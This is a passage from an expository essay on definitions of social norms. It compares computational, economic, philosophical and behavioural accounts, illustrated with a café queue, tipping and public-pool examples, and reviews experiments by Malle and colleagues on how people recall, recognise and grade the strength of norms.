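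The Rome group built these ideas into a computer model of an agent called EMIL-A. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization*, describe its modules and extend it. In the café, the process runs as follows:

1. **Recognition.** The newcomer sees people standing in line, or hears someone say "the back is over there", and interprets this as a sign of a norm.
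2. **Normative beliefs.** She forms three: that a norm prescribes queuing, that it applies to her, and that people back it with rewards or sanctions, which may be informal.
3. **Normative goal.** She adopts the goal of queuing. Before internalisation she does so as a means of avoiding punishment or gaining rewards.
4. **Intention.** The normative goal competes with her other goals, such as catching a train. If it wins, she intends to queue and does.

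Andrighetto and Conte (2012), in *Cognitive dynamics of norm compliance. From norm adoption to flexible automated conformity*, distinguish the last two steps, adoption and compliance. Adoption produces a normative goal and compliance carries it out, and each can happen in several ways. Someone can therefore adopt the goal of queuing and still jump the queue.

The three normative beliefs only partly match the compliance and expectation beliefs. The belief that a norm applies to oneself distinguishes the sociologist who studies a library from its readers, and does so more clearly than the idea of a "represented instruction". The enforcement belief adds sanctions, which Malle and colleagues leave out. None of the three beliefs is about whether other people comply. Their compliance instead affects the norm's *salience*, which is how prominent and active the agent perceives the norm to be within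 the group. EMIL agents can therefore respond gradually as compliance falls, with no fixed level of compliance at which the norm ceases to exist.

Castelfranchi also sets a stricter standard than Malle and colleagues for the motive behind compliance. He imagines a pregnant woman on a bus who regards another passenger's seat as hers by right. If the passenger gets up because the bus has reached his stop, because he feels pity or fear, or because she offers him two dollars, she gets the seat but he has not acknowledged her right. Castelfranchi writes that people should ideally follow a norm out of respect for its authority. A customer who queues because most people do, and because they would make a scene if she did not, complies by Malle and colleagues' 2019 standard but falls short of Castelfranchi's ideal.

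### When a norm turns into a goal

People often keep following norms when nobody would punish them for stopping. Villatoro and colleagues define *internalisation* as the process by which someone comes to follow a norm as an end in itself rather than for external rewards and punishments, and they distinguish three levels of it.

At the first level, the normative goal no longer depends on the belief about enforcement. The customer queues even when she thinks nobody would object to her jumping ahead, and if she does jump, she punishes herself with guilt. At the second, she pursues the goal whether or not she still believes in the norm. For example, a person becomes a vegetarian on ethical grounds, grows to dislike the taste of meat, and then avoids it for that reason. At the third, compliance is automatic, as when a driver brakes at a red light without deciding to.

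The extended model, EMIL-I-A, covers only the first level. An agent internalises a norm when its salience is high and the agent has weighed the costs and benefits repeatedly with the same result. A customer who has compared 5 with 3 every morning for a month can stop comparing them. If salience later falls below a threshold, for instance because she sees many people break the norm, she starts calculating again.

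Internalisation therefore changes the result of the change-of-belief test, but not permanently in this model. Suppose the customer comes to believe that people have stopped enforcing the queue. She keeps waiting, because her goal no longer depends on enforcement. If she then sees that only 20 per cent of customers queue, she may wait for a few more days while salience falls, then go back to weighing the two options and jump the queue. Researchers running a short experiment could easily mistake her for someone with a fixed goal of orderliness.

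Villatoro and colleagues consider all three levels reversible. This is plausible for the driver, who can override her braking when a police officer waves her through. It is less plausible for the vegetarian, who is unlikely to regain a taste for meat if she learns that other people have started eating it again. By the change-of-belief test, she now simply has a goal. The same conclusion follows from the 2019 definition of norm compliance, because her beliefs about other people are no longer among her reasons. Her goal still has a social history, which anyone explaining why her whole town avoids meat would need to know.

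When conditions in a simulated market for web services were changing and unpredictable, agents that could internalise norms adapted better and cooperated more than agents that acted only on calculations of self-interest. This shows that the model can work, but it is weak evidence about human beings. The comparison also didn't include agents that calculated their utility and put some value on the norm, which might have done as well.

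### Is a norm only a wish to conform, or a cost?

A sceptic could say that we don't need a separate concept of a norm here, because the norm-follower in the café has the goal of doing what others do and demand. If she has that goal and ordinary beliefs about queuing, she waits or jumps the queue in exactly the same cases as she would if she were following a norm. Changing her two beliefs therefore couldn't show which description is correct.

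The sceptic is right that a wish to conform can explain why a norm moves someone, but to know that she should stand in line, she also has to represent what people do and demand in this café. That information is the norm representation. A person can also have the representation without the wish. A teenager who jumps queues to annoy adults enjoys it only because he knows that the norm exists and applies to him. In Castelfranchi's terms, he cannot cancel the duty by refusing the action.

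The other way to do without a separate concept is to treat the norm as a cost in a *utility function*, a formula that scores each option so that the agent can choose the highest. Hollander and Wu (2011) report in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* that research on the social impact of norms treats them as costs to the parties in an interaction. *NormGym* contains a simple current version, in which a newcomer earns a reward for its own task, minus a fixed penalty λ whenever the community sanctions it. If jumping a queue brought a task reward of 3 and a guaranteed penalty of 5, the newcomer would lose 2 by jumping and would do better to wait.

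*Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (2026) has a richer formula. The utility of following a norm is the sum of an intrinsic term, a social term that depends on the share of other people who follow it, and a random shock. Leaving out the shock, the utility of queuing could be

U(wait) = δ + s × p

where δ is what waiting is worth in itself, p is the share of people who the customer believes queue, and s is the weight she gives to that share. With δ = 0.5 and s = 5, waiting is worth 5 when p is 90 per cent and 1.5 when it is 20 per cent. Since jumping is worth 3, she waits in the first case and jumps in the second, and she switches at exactly 50 per cent. The orderly customer has δ = 5 and s = 0, so he always waits. This one formula reproduces what both customers did when believed compliance fell.

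The formula does not match the definition in every respect. If jumping is worth 4 and 60 per cent of people queue, the formula values waiting at only 3.5, so the customer jumps. Under the definition with a majority threshold, both her beliefs still hold, so waiting is still worth 5 and she waits. The formula also has no term for demand. *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* lets the social term represent either sanctions or the returns from conformity, and treats the two as equivalent. They may be equivalent in a given set of data, but if the café is empty except for a barista with her back turned, someone who fears sanctions would push past the rope, while someone who wants to conform might not.

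A utility function can account for all of this if it includes a threshold, a term for demand and another for being watched. The weight on a norm can also change over time. In *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), a norm becomes more salient to an agent when more of its peers comply and when the agent itself complies, so a customer who waits today gives the norm more weight tomorrow. With enough such terms, a utility function could probably reproduce any choice that a norm-follower makes.

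That flexibility makes it useful for predicting choices but weak evidence that norms are only costs. In *NormGym*, the norm is a rule that classifies each move as permissible or impermissible, and the program calculates the sanction from that classification. If the designers set λ to zero, the newcomer would have no reason to care about the norm, but the same moves would still be impermissible.

Treating a norm as a loss of utility also leaves out what people do with norms besides obeying them. If an agent loses utility by jumping a queue, that alone gives it no reason to object when somebody else jumps. According to *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000), a survey of theories of social norms, a norm's normativity is whatever members of a group appeal to when they hold one another accountable. People who challenge a queue-jumper tell him that there is a queue, rather than that jumping will lower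 his utility, even if both are true.

Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, make better use of the same mathematics. They place rival theories of why people comply with norms within reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to choose actions that bring reward, and look for the specific variables that a norm might alter. In the café, a customer may wait because she predicts that jumping the queue will lead to an argument, because waiting is rewarding in itself, or because waiting has been rewarded so often that she no longer considers anything else. In an agent that learns by reinforcement, these correspond to changes in its predictions about consequences, its rewards, and its learned habits. Each would respond differently if other people stopped queuing, and a single cost term would hide those differences.

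Morris and Cushman use "comply" for anyone who does what a norm prescribes, whatever the psychology behind it. The customer who waits because she is in no hurry complies in their sense, but not in that of Malle and colleagues. The broad definition suits Morris and Cushman's purpose because a theory of why people comply should not define the word in a way that assumes one answer.

### Where the motive comes from

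In the café example, waiting was worth 5 to the norm-follower as long as she held her two beliefs. The definition by Malle and colleagues does not imply that value, because a person can believe that everyone queues and that everyone demands it, and still not care.

It makes more sense to read the instruction in the first condition as one that the agent takes to apply to itself and may still refuse. This reading leaves the gap open, although Malle and colleagues sometimes describe an instruction as a self-instruction that motivates a person to act. If every represented instruction motivated action, the teenager who jumps queues for fun would have no norm representation, and the definition would contain a motive without explaining it. The 2019 paper also separates having a norm representation from trying to follow the instruction, which would be unnecessary if the first always brought about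 the second.

Other theories do offer a motive for following norms. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* describes accounts in which people have a distinctive "norm system" that disposes them to conform to local norms and to enforce them on others. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich are among those who treat this motivation as intrinsic. Castelfranchi explains conformity by respect for authority, and economists often explain it by sanctions. The definition is compatible with all of these explanations, which is useful for a concept meant to cover both people and robots.

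The definition leaves the robot's builder to decide why the robot follows a norm. Two robots could have the same instruction to queue and the same two beliefs about the customers around them, but behave differently because their goals differ. A robot that queues to avoid complaints may stop when the café is empty, while one that queues to match the majority will start pushing when the majority does.

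## Rival definitions of a norm

Some rival definitions include motivation, which Malle and colleagues leave out of theirs. Others drop the requirement that people comply, or any reference to what people think. Hechter and Opp, in their *Introduction* to a volume on how norms emerge, note that researchers can hardly agree on how to measure norms without a common definition.

### Bicchieri's conditional preference

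Cristina Bicchieri puts a preference at the centre of her definition. In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, she considers a behavioural rule R, a population P and a type of situation S in which people's interests partly conflict. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

1. **Contingency.** The person knows that the rule exists and applies to situations of type S.
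2. **Conditional preference.** The person prefers to conform to R in those situations, provided that (a) and either (b) or (b′) hold:
   - (a) *Empirical expectations:* the person believes that enough of P conforms to R.
   - (b) *Normative expectations:* the person believes that enough of P expects him or her to conform.
   - (b′) *Normative expectations with sanctions:* the person believes that enough of P expects him or her to conform, prefers it, and may sanction what he or she does.

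The last two options cover people who feel obliged to meet an expectation they find reasonable and people who also need the prospect of praise or blame. Bicchieri uses "expects" to mean that people think there is an obligation.

One of her examples is a traveller who leaves a tip at a roadside diner she will probably never visit again. The traveller might like to keep the money, but she prefers to tip as long as she believes that other customers do and that people think she should. If she stopped believing either, she would no longer want to tip.

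Bicchieri calls people with such a preference conditional followers, and says a norm exists when there are enough of them, whether or not they follow it. Suppose 80 of a diner's 100 customers would tip if they had the right expectations, but only 50 have them. The norm exists because of the 80, and 50 follow it. If a rumour then convinces everyone that nobody tips any more, all 50 stop. On Bicchieri's definition, the diner still has a tipping norm, which nobody follows. On the three-condition definition, the customers no longer represent tipping as a norm, because they have lost the compliance belief.

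The two definitions also differ on a diner where every customer tips out of sympathy for the staff. Each would tip even if nobody else did, and each insists that the others tip too. Tipping is a norm there by the 2019 community definition, because enough people follow the instruction to tip and demand that others follow it. For Bicchieri it isn't a social norm, because nobody's preference for tipping depends on anybody else. By the strict standard for compliance that Malle and colleagues set, none of these customers complies with the norm, even though they all tip.

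Bicchieri also uses conditional preferences to sort other kinds of behaviour. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but she calls this a collective habit because they would wear them whatever their neighbours did. Following a fashion depends on what other people wear, but not on what they think one ought to wear, so she calls it a descriptive norm. A convention, such as the hand signals of stock traders, is a descriptive norm that people follow because they all do better by coordinating. Moral norms require an unconditional commitment, at least in principle, although she concedes that even these commitments can give way, as the testimony of concentration camp survivors shows.

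Social norms, unlike conventions, often require people to give something up. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In her version, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other player with 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks the outcomes differently. Mutual cooperation comes first, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and being cheated comes last. If we give these outcomes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and p is the probability that the other player cooperates, then

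cooperating is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

defecting is worth 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

and she cooperates when p is above one half. The exact threshold depends on the values, which are arbitrary beyond their order, but any values in this order produce a threshold somewhere. This fits a common finding that Bicchieri cites, in which cooperation in repeated games starts high and falls steeply once some players defect.

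### Norms as attitudes that a group shares

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), the philosophers Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define norms as clusters of normative attitudes. Their definition requires neither compliance nor a preference for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count a principle as a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of the members have attitudes that correspond to it, and a significant proportion know that a significant proportion have those attitudes.

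In *Norms, Attitudes, and Compliance*, a review of Brennan and colleagues' book, Galoob and Hill (2015) write that the attitudes that count include judging that an action is forbidden, having normative expectations of others, and feeling, or being disposed to feel, resentment or indignation. Brennan and colleagues think the main function of norms is to make people accountable to one another, and a norm can do that even when many people break it.

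Brennan and colleagues give the example of a community where people routinely urinate in public swimming pools despite a rule against it. They conclude that the norm exists, although hardly anyone follows it, because the swimmers judge that one mustn't do it and disapprove of anyone who does.

There is no such norm under the community definition of Malle and colleagues, because too few people comply. It is less clear what an individual swimmer represents. Since nobody can see who is breaking the rule, a swimmer may think he is one of very few offenders, in which case he has a complete norm representation. If the pool then published a chemical analysis of the water, the swimmers would stop believing that enough people comply. They would therefore no longer have the norm representation, though they would disapprove as much as before.

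The compliance condition has trouble with cases like the pool, where people demand what hardly anyone does. The swimmers seem to be breaking their own norm, but if the norm ended when the analysis came out, they have no norm left to break. Malle and colleagues could still describe the pool as a place with high demand and low prevalence, but that description would rest entirely on the two measurements, and it would hardly matter whether we called the rule a norm.

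Sometimes it isn't clear what would count as compliance. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and hunted alone to avoid sharing what they caught. Bicchieri argues that only a norm of reciprocity explains this behaviour, although nobody was observed returning a favour. Nobody was breaking the norm either. If there are no favours to return, the share of people who return them is zero out of zero, so the compliance condition can't be evaluated.

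Brennan and colleagues require attitudes to be real and others to *know* about them, which is a stricter condition than Malle and colleagues set. Bicchieri describes how women might all wear a veil that most of them dislike, because each believes that many people think she should. Suppose that hardly anyone in one town really thinks so. Brennan and colleagues would have to say that the town has no norm of veiling, whereas for Bicchieri it has one, and people follow it. By the three conditions, each woman has a complete norm representation, although her expectation belief is false.

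The compliance condition helps with another example, which Brennan and colleagues use against Bicchieri. They imagine a people, the Chastians, who nearly all behave chastely but would want to follow an unchaste rule if others followed it and expected them to. As Galoob and Hill report the argument, Bicchieri's definition implies that the Chastians have a norm of unchaste behaviour, which they plainly don't.

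Bicchieri could reply that the Chastians don't meet her first condition, since there is no unchaste rule for them to know about. The strength of this reply depends on what it takes for a rule to exist before it is a norm. She seems to require little, since she counts "walk on the left side of the sidewalk" and "walk on the right side" as two descriptive norms and says that the unused one still exists as a possibility. The three-condition definition avoids the problem because no Chastian believes that the others behave unchastely.

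### Norms as ends in themselves

Someone who tips only to avoid a scowl seems to relate to the rule differently from someone who would feel bad about not tipping. Sripada and Stich (2012) make the second motivation central in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, first published in 2006. They describe a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do, independently of any legal or social institution. On their account, people are motivated to comply with norms as ultimate ends and typically respond to violations with anger and blame.

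Sripada and Stich call this motivation intrinsic. They claim that it adds something beyond self-interest, but not that people always obey norms or have no other reasons for obeying. They offer their account as a rough way to pick out a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not we have a word for it, rather than as a formal definition. A theory of the mind would then establish what can enter a person's "norm database".

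Some of their evidence comes from an experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which 240 people played a game in groups of four. Each player had 20 units to keep or invest, and each invested unit paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. If everyone invested everything, each player would end up with 32 units, but a player who kept everything while the others invested everything would end up with 44. In one version, players could pay 1 unit to deduct 3 units from another player.

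The groups changed after every round and the players were anonymous, so people who punished could not benefit if the offender behaved better afterwards. Even so, 84.3 per cent punished somebody at least once in six rounds, and 34.3 per cent did so five times or more.

This is good evidence against narrow self-interest but weaker evidence of a norm, because a player might punish out of anger at losing money, without thinking anyone had broken a rule. Sripada and Stich partly answer this objection by citing later studies in which mere observers also paid to punish violations.

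These results do not refute Bicchieri, since a motive can be both intrinsic, which concerns why someone follows a rule, and conditional, which concerns when they follow it. Sripada and Stich cite tipping at a highway restaurant one will never revisit as compliance that self-interest does not plausibly explain. A traveller who tips there may want only to do the right thing, yet stop if she learns that nobody else tips. Bicchieri uses much the same example, but adds that a person who tips there may not tip in a foreign country, which would be surprising if the person were obeying a fixed personal rule.

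Sripada and Stich's account differs more clearly from the three-condition definition when someone moves away from the place where she learned a norm. Suppose a woman grew up in a village where people considered it wrong to throw away bread. She now lives in a city, and she knows that everyone there throws it away and nobody minds. She still can't bring herself to do it, and she gets angry when her flatmate does. This is still a norm for her by Sripada and Stich's account, but the three-condition definition makes it a private rule, at least if the relevant community is the city. If she still thinks of herself as a villager, she may still hold both beliefs that the definition requires.

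### Is Bicchieri's account too narrow?

In *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology* (2018), the philosophers Daniel Kelly and Taylor Davis accept that Bicchieri accurately explains the norms that fit her conditions, which they call "Bicchieri-norms". But they think her account is "too restricted in scope" to be a complete theory of norms.

The "Minimal Account" builds on Sripada and Stich and is meant to cover norms of morality, etiquette, religion, language and even logic. On this account, a person who has acquired a norm, rather than merely understood a rule, is motivated both to obey it and to enforce it on others. Someone who met all three of Malle and colleagues' conditions but lacked this motivation would not have acquired the norm.

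Kelly and Davis also think that the ordinary vocabulary of beliefs and desires is too limited for a theory of norms. They prefer to describe the partly inherited mechanisms of a "norm system". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* explains that theories of this kind can appeal to processes that are little like beliefs and desires. If relying on beliefs and desires is a weakness in Bicchieri's account, it is also a weakness in the three-condition definition, because two of its conditions are beliefs.

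Bicchieri has good answers to some of these objections. She did not set out to define every norm, and she deliberately separates social norms from moral ones. She also doesn't assume that people work through her conditions before acting. She calls her definition a "rational reconstruction" and treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which people may notice only when something disrupts those dispositions. For example, a person who tells the truth automatically may not realize that his honesty depended on other people's until he is surrounded by liars.

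Her narrower category also helps people who want to change behaviour. Her later chapter *Diagnosing Norms* compares two groups that marry off their daughters at puberty. Both believe that young brides are safer and more valuable, and both put parents under intense pressure, but only the first group thinks that its religion requires early marriage. Safe schools and payments for attendance might change minds in the second group, but they would not change the first group's religious commitment, which does not depend on what the neighbours do or think. Treating both practices simply as norms with intrinsic motivation would obscure this difference.

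Kelly and Davis regard the two approaches as largely compatible and agree that reformers who want to change a Bicchieri-norm must change what people believe about one another's beliefs. Their objection therefore counts against her account as a general theory of norms, which she did not claim it was, but does little to undermine it as an account of social norms. They hold that norms imply punishment and reward, so their own broader account would have trouble explaining a norm that a community has never needed to enforce.

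### Norms as patterns of behaviour

The simplest definitions don't mention mental states. Galoob and Hill report that most legal scholars who write about norms treat them primarily as regularities of behaviour, often with further requirements such as sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two definitions that rely on sanctions. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held that a norm exists wherever people regularly act in a certain way and others punish them if they don't. The sociologist James Coleman defined a norm as the set of sanctions that directs a behaviour.

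A behavioural definition is attractive because researchers can observe behaviour directly. They can work out a community's norms from what its members do, even if they can't interview them. As Galoob and Hill point out, this also helps when people follow a norm they couldn't put into words. The definition also leads to testable predictions, such as that more people will comply with a norm when it is made more prominent.

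But we can't tell compliance from coincidence by counting behaviour. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers slow down outside a school, 45 because other drivers do and the parents insist on it, and 45 because there is a large pothole. An observer at the roadside would record 90 per cent compliance. If the council filled in the pothole, the figure would drop to 45 per cent, which the observer could not have predicted from the original count. Bicchieri objects that brushing one's teeth in the morning would also be a norm by this standard.

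Adding punishment to the definition rules out toothbrushing, since nobody punishes people who don't brush, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Hechter and Opp describe a definition under which a regular behaviour is a norm if people who deviate from it incur costs. Suppose muggers rob anyone who crosses a park after dark, so nearly everyone walks around it. Avoiding the park is a norm under that definition, because the behaviour is regular and people who deviate from it are robbed. The three-condition definition excludes it because nobody demands that others avoid the park.

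A robbery isn't a punishment, because the muggers are not responding to a breach of any rule. A defender could make this reply, but it depends on the muggers' reasons, which the definition was supposed to leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players in that game punish a defector by defecting themselves, so someone who sees only the moves can't tell a violation from a punishment.

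Behavioural definitions also leave out norms about how people should think. Galoob and Hill cite fiduciary duties, which people such as trustees owe to those whose interests they look after. These duties govern how a trustee deliberates as well as what she does. A trustee who picks a sound investment only because her cousin sells it may have breached her duty, even though her purchase looks the same as an honest one.

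The advantage in measurement has shrunk because researchers have found ways to measure beliefs about norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method by the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber in which participants rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn money if their rating matches the one most others give. This rewards them for reporting what they think the group believes rather than their own opinion. The ratings come close to measuring the expectation belief, but they don't measure whether people think others comply.

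### Four test cases

The table applies the definitions to four rules. The moral rule is one against killing, which nearly everyone keeps and demands of others but would keep regardless. The broken rule is the swimming pool rule, after the swimmers have learned how many people break it. The entries for driving on the right depend on the assumption that drivers blame anyone who endangers them by using the wrong side. The habit is brushing one's teeth, assuming nobody minds if other people don't.

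| Definition | Unconditional moral rule | Widely broken but demanded | Driving on the right | Widespread habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three conditions | Norm | Not a norm | Norm | Not a norm |
| Conditional preference | Moral norm, not a social norm | Social norm if enough people would comply given the right expectations | Convention that can become a social norm | Not a norm |
| Shared normative attitudes | Norm | Norm | Norm | Not a norm |
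| Ends in themselves | Norm | Norm for those with the intrinsic motivation | Only if people also value keeping right for its own sake | Not a norm |
| Regular behaviour | Norm | Not a norm | Norm | Norm |
| Regular behaviour with punished deviation | Norm | Not a norm | Norm | Not a norm |

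## Experiments on how people recall and recognise norms

Test cases such as toothbrushing show where definitions of a norm disagree, but not what people have in mind when they walk into a library. In 2021 Malle and colleagues tried to measure some of this by asking people to recall norms in one task and recognise them in another. Both tasks used photographs of the same eight scenes: a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public toilet, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library.

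### Listing norms from a picture

In the recall task, 119 online workers each saw four of the pictures. They read a sentence describing the role to imagine, such as farm worker, and then had up to a minute to type answers. Some were asked what they were supposed to do there, others what they were allowed to do, and others what they were not allowed to do. Two coders grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk".

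People came up with an average of 6.4 prescriptions and 7.0 permissions per scene, but only about 5 prohibitions. They also agreed less about prohibitions. On average, each of the ten most common prescriptions for a scene was given by 37 per cent of the people who answered that question, compared with 27 per cent for prohibitions. Because participants were split across three questions and two sets of pictures, only about 20 people answered each question about each scene, so 37 per cent is roughly seven people.

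The types of norm differed most in how closely they were tied to a scene. Of the 80 prescriptions counted (the ten most common for each of the eight scenes), 70 (87.5 per cent) came up for only one scene. So did 82.5 per cent of permissions, but only 39 of the 80 prohibitions (48.8 per cent). This supports including context in the definition of a norm, at least for prescriptions. However, some of the scenes, such as a cave and a boardroom, have little in common, which makes unique answers more likely. More similar scenes, such as eight kinds of restaurant, would probably share many more norms.

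Malle and colleagues suggest that prohibitions are harder to recall because people need them only when they consider the forbidden action, whereas they need prescriptions as soon as they arrive somewhere, to know what to do. Beaches that forbid nudity need an explicit rule because some other beaches permit it. Murder is forbidden on every beach, so thinking of that rule on each visit would waste effort. This explanation fits the idea that prohibitions work by stopping goals that an agent already has.

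### Saying yes or no to 14 actions

If people think of a prohibition only when they consider the action, then suggesting the action should help them recall it. In the recognition task, participants saw a scene and then 14 actions, one at a time. For each action, they answered yes or no to a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" Seven actions were *local*, meaning that people in the recall task had often listed them for that scene. The other seven were *non-local*, meaning that people had often listed them for other scenes. For example, the library's non-local permissions included eating, which came from the beach, and running, which came from the jogging path.

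Malle and colleagues recruited 360 people and analysed the answers of 322. They excluded 17 for saying yes to five or fewer of the 28 local actions, reasoning that these people had misunderstood or weren't cooperating. The rule is reasonable, but it slightly raises the figures for local actions.

| Type of norm | Yes to local actions | Yes to non-local actions | Time to say yes, local | Time to say yes, non-local |
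|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permission | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibition | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

People accepted local prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than non-local ones, probably because the picture had already brought the local norms to mind when the word appeared on the screen.

For prohibitions the difference was reversed, and people were slower to accept the local ones. The hypothesis had predicted no difference, and Malle and colleagues say they have no ready explanation. The reversal may be due to chance, since a replication that was under way with new scenes found equally slow responses to local and non-local prohibitions. The finding that people are slower to respond to prohibitions in general seems more reliable. The wording "not allowed" contains a negation, which takes time to process,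 and people took about 100 milliseconds longer with it than with "forbidden". But they were also slower with "forbidden" than with any of the questions about prescriptions and permissions.

The paper also reports *d′*, a standard measure of how well people tell two categories apart:

d′ = z(share of yes to local actions) − z(share of yes to non-local actions)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means that people say yes equally often to local and non-local norms. The percentages in the table give a d′ of about 1.6 for prescriptions and 0.5 for prohibitions. Averaging the participants' individual scores gives 1.44 and 0.50. Malle and colleagues conclude that people have real difficulty telling local prohibitions from non-local ones.

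That conclusion seems too strong. The formula treats every yes to a non-local action as a mistake, but about half of the common prohibitions had come up for more than one scene. Someone who says yes to a boardroom rule in the library is right if the rule also holds there. Better evidence that people are less sure about prohibitions is that participants accepted only 83 per cent of the local ones.

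Recall alone makes norms look less widely shared and more specific to a scene than they are. When asked to recognise norms, people accept nearly all the local prescriptions and permissions, including ones they would often fail to list. They also accept half of the prescriptions that come from other scenes.

A 2017 paper by Sarathy and colleagues reports similar results, probably from the same people. Participants accepted 97.2 per cent of local permissions, in about 1,100 milliseconds, and 66.1 per cent of non-local ones. Sarathy and colleagues had also recruited 360 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and they used the same pictures, the same questions and 14 actions per scene. The small differences between their percentages and those of 2021 could easily come from different exclusions and a different statistical model. It is safest to count the two reports as one experiment, whose answers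 Sarathy and colleagues also used to test a learning algorithm. The recall data may overlap as well, although the 2017 paper gives a sample of 100 rather than 119.

### What people would want to do

Malle and colleagues ran a larger replication, with 120 people for each type of norm and 30 seconds per scene. Prohibitions again ranked below prescriptions in number, agreement and specificity, this time with the word "forbidden" in the question. The researchers also asked what people would *want* to do in each scene, to check whether "What are you supposed to do here?" was just measuring preferences. The answers overlapped with the prescriptions but were clearly distinguishable from them.

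Some overlap is expected, because a hungry diner both wants to order and is supposed to. The differences between the lists are some evidence that people distinguish norms from goals, as the definition implies, though not strong evidence. The paper only summarises the replication and doesn't report how large the overlap was. Different answers also don't show that beliefs about other people cause the difference. A picture of a medicine bottle would also get different answers to the two questions, because people are supposed to take two tablets a day and may not want to, but that is a doctor's instruction and not a social norm.

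In response to another question, participants said what came to mind. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions shared its content with a common answer to this question. So the recall task doesn't just collect associations with the picture. For example, people associate tables with chairs, but the norm is to eat at tables and sit on chairs.

### Agreement is not prevalence

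Percentages from the recall task, which the 2019 paper called "prevalence", measure how many respondents listed a norm, not how many people obey it. In the 2017 data, 84 per cent of those who answered the permission question about the library listed reading and 32 per cent listed being quiet, but this doesn't mean that only a third of library users are quiet.

Neither task measures the compliance belief. A participant who says that one is supposed to be quiet in a library might think that 90 per cent of readers are quiet, or 20 per cent. "Supposed to" suggests that somebody requires quiet, so the answers may partly reflect the expectation belief, but they don't show how many people the participant thinks require it. The same answers could also come from someone with a private rule, or from the visiting sociologist who knows the library's customs and ignores them. Asking participants how many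 of 100 readers keep quiet, and how many insist on it, would have helped.

The response times are similarly limited, because a fast yes shows that the answer was easy to reach but not what the participant based it on.

### From "frowned upon" to "forbidden"

Talking on the phone in a train is less strongly prohibited than pushing another passenger to the ground, though logicians usually treat an action as either forbidden or not. In four studies of norm strength published in 2020, Malle tested whether people agree on how to rank the words that express such differences.

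In the first study, 94 people ranked 23 terms for either prescriptions or prohibitions. The typical person's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.60 for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions. In the second, nearly 400 people rated shorter lists of terms from 1 to 10, and the average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the earlier ranks. Ratings of words that appeared in two lists with different neighbours differed by only 0.09 points on average. In the third, about 200 people imagined joining a new community and rated how strongly it wanted its members to do, or not do, something described by a term such as "required" or "forbidden". In the fourth, 190 people both ranked and rated eight terms, and Malle kept those that were clearly separated from one another on both measures.

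| Prescription | Mean strength (1–11) | Prohibition | Mean strength (1–11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |

People who have to put words in order will produce an order even if they had none in mind before. Malle answers that they would not have produced the same order if the words were synonyms. That seems right, although the means in the table leave out the few people whose order ran against the group's, which makes the agreement look slightly closer than it was.

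Individual words are less stable than the scale as a whole. In the second study "called for" and "expected" were statistically indistinguishable, but in the fourth they were a point and a half apart. Malle also leaves open whether the scale's steps are equal, so a robot's designer couldn't infer that people demand a "required" action almost twice as strongly as a "suggested" one, even though "required" scores almost twice as high.

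The third and fourth studies come closer to measuring the expectation belief than either of the picture tasks does, because participants judged how strongly a community wants something. But the community was imaginary, and the behaviour was an unspecified "this". The results show that English speakers share a vocabulary for grading how strong a demand is. They do not show that someone who represents the rule about phones in libraries also stores its strength, though that is plausible.

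Studies of how people judge causes support the same conclusion. When something goes wrong, people tend to see whoever broke a norm as the cause. In studies with 479 participants in total, García Olier found that this judgement also depends on how strong the norm was. Strength in these studies could mean strictness, explicitness or the punishment attached, so it isn't a measure of demand alone.

### Does the definition ask for too much thought?

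Most people lower their voices in a library without thinking about anyone else. A definition that requires two beliefs about other people can seem to over-intellectualise this automatic behaviour.

The social psychologists Henk Aarts and Ap Dijksterhuis, in *The Silence of the Library* (2003), treated norms of this kind as learned associations between a place and a way of behaving. In one experiment, 69 students looked at a picture of either a library or an empty railway platform, and some expected to visit the place afterwards. They then read ten words aloud into a microphone, supposedly to help design a communication system. Students who expected to go to the library spoke at 83.2 decibels on average, compared with 84.5 for those who expected to go to the station and 84.6 for those who had only looked at the library. None of the students seemed aware that the picture might have affected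 their voices.

If this is right, a norm can guide a person's behaviour even when they aren't thinking about other people. It also needs a goal to activate it, because the picture had no effect on students who weren't planning a visit.

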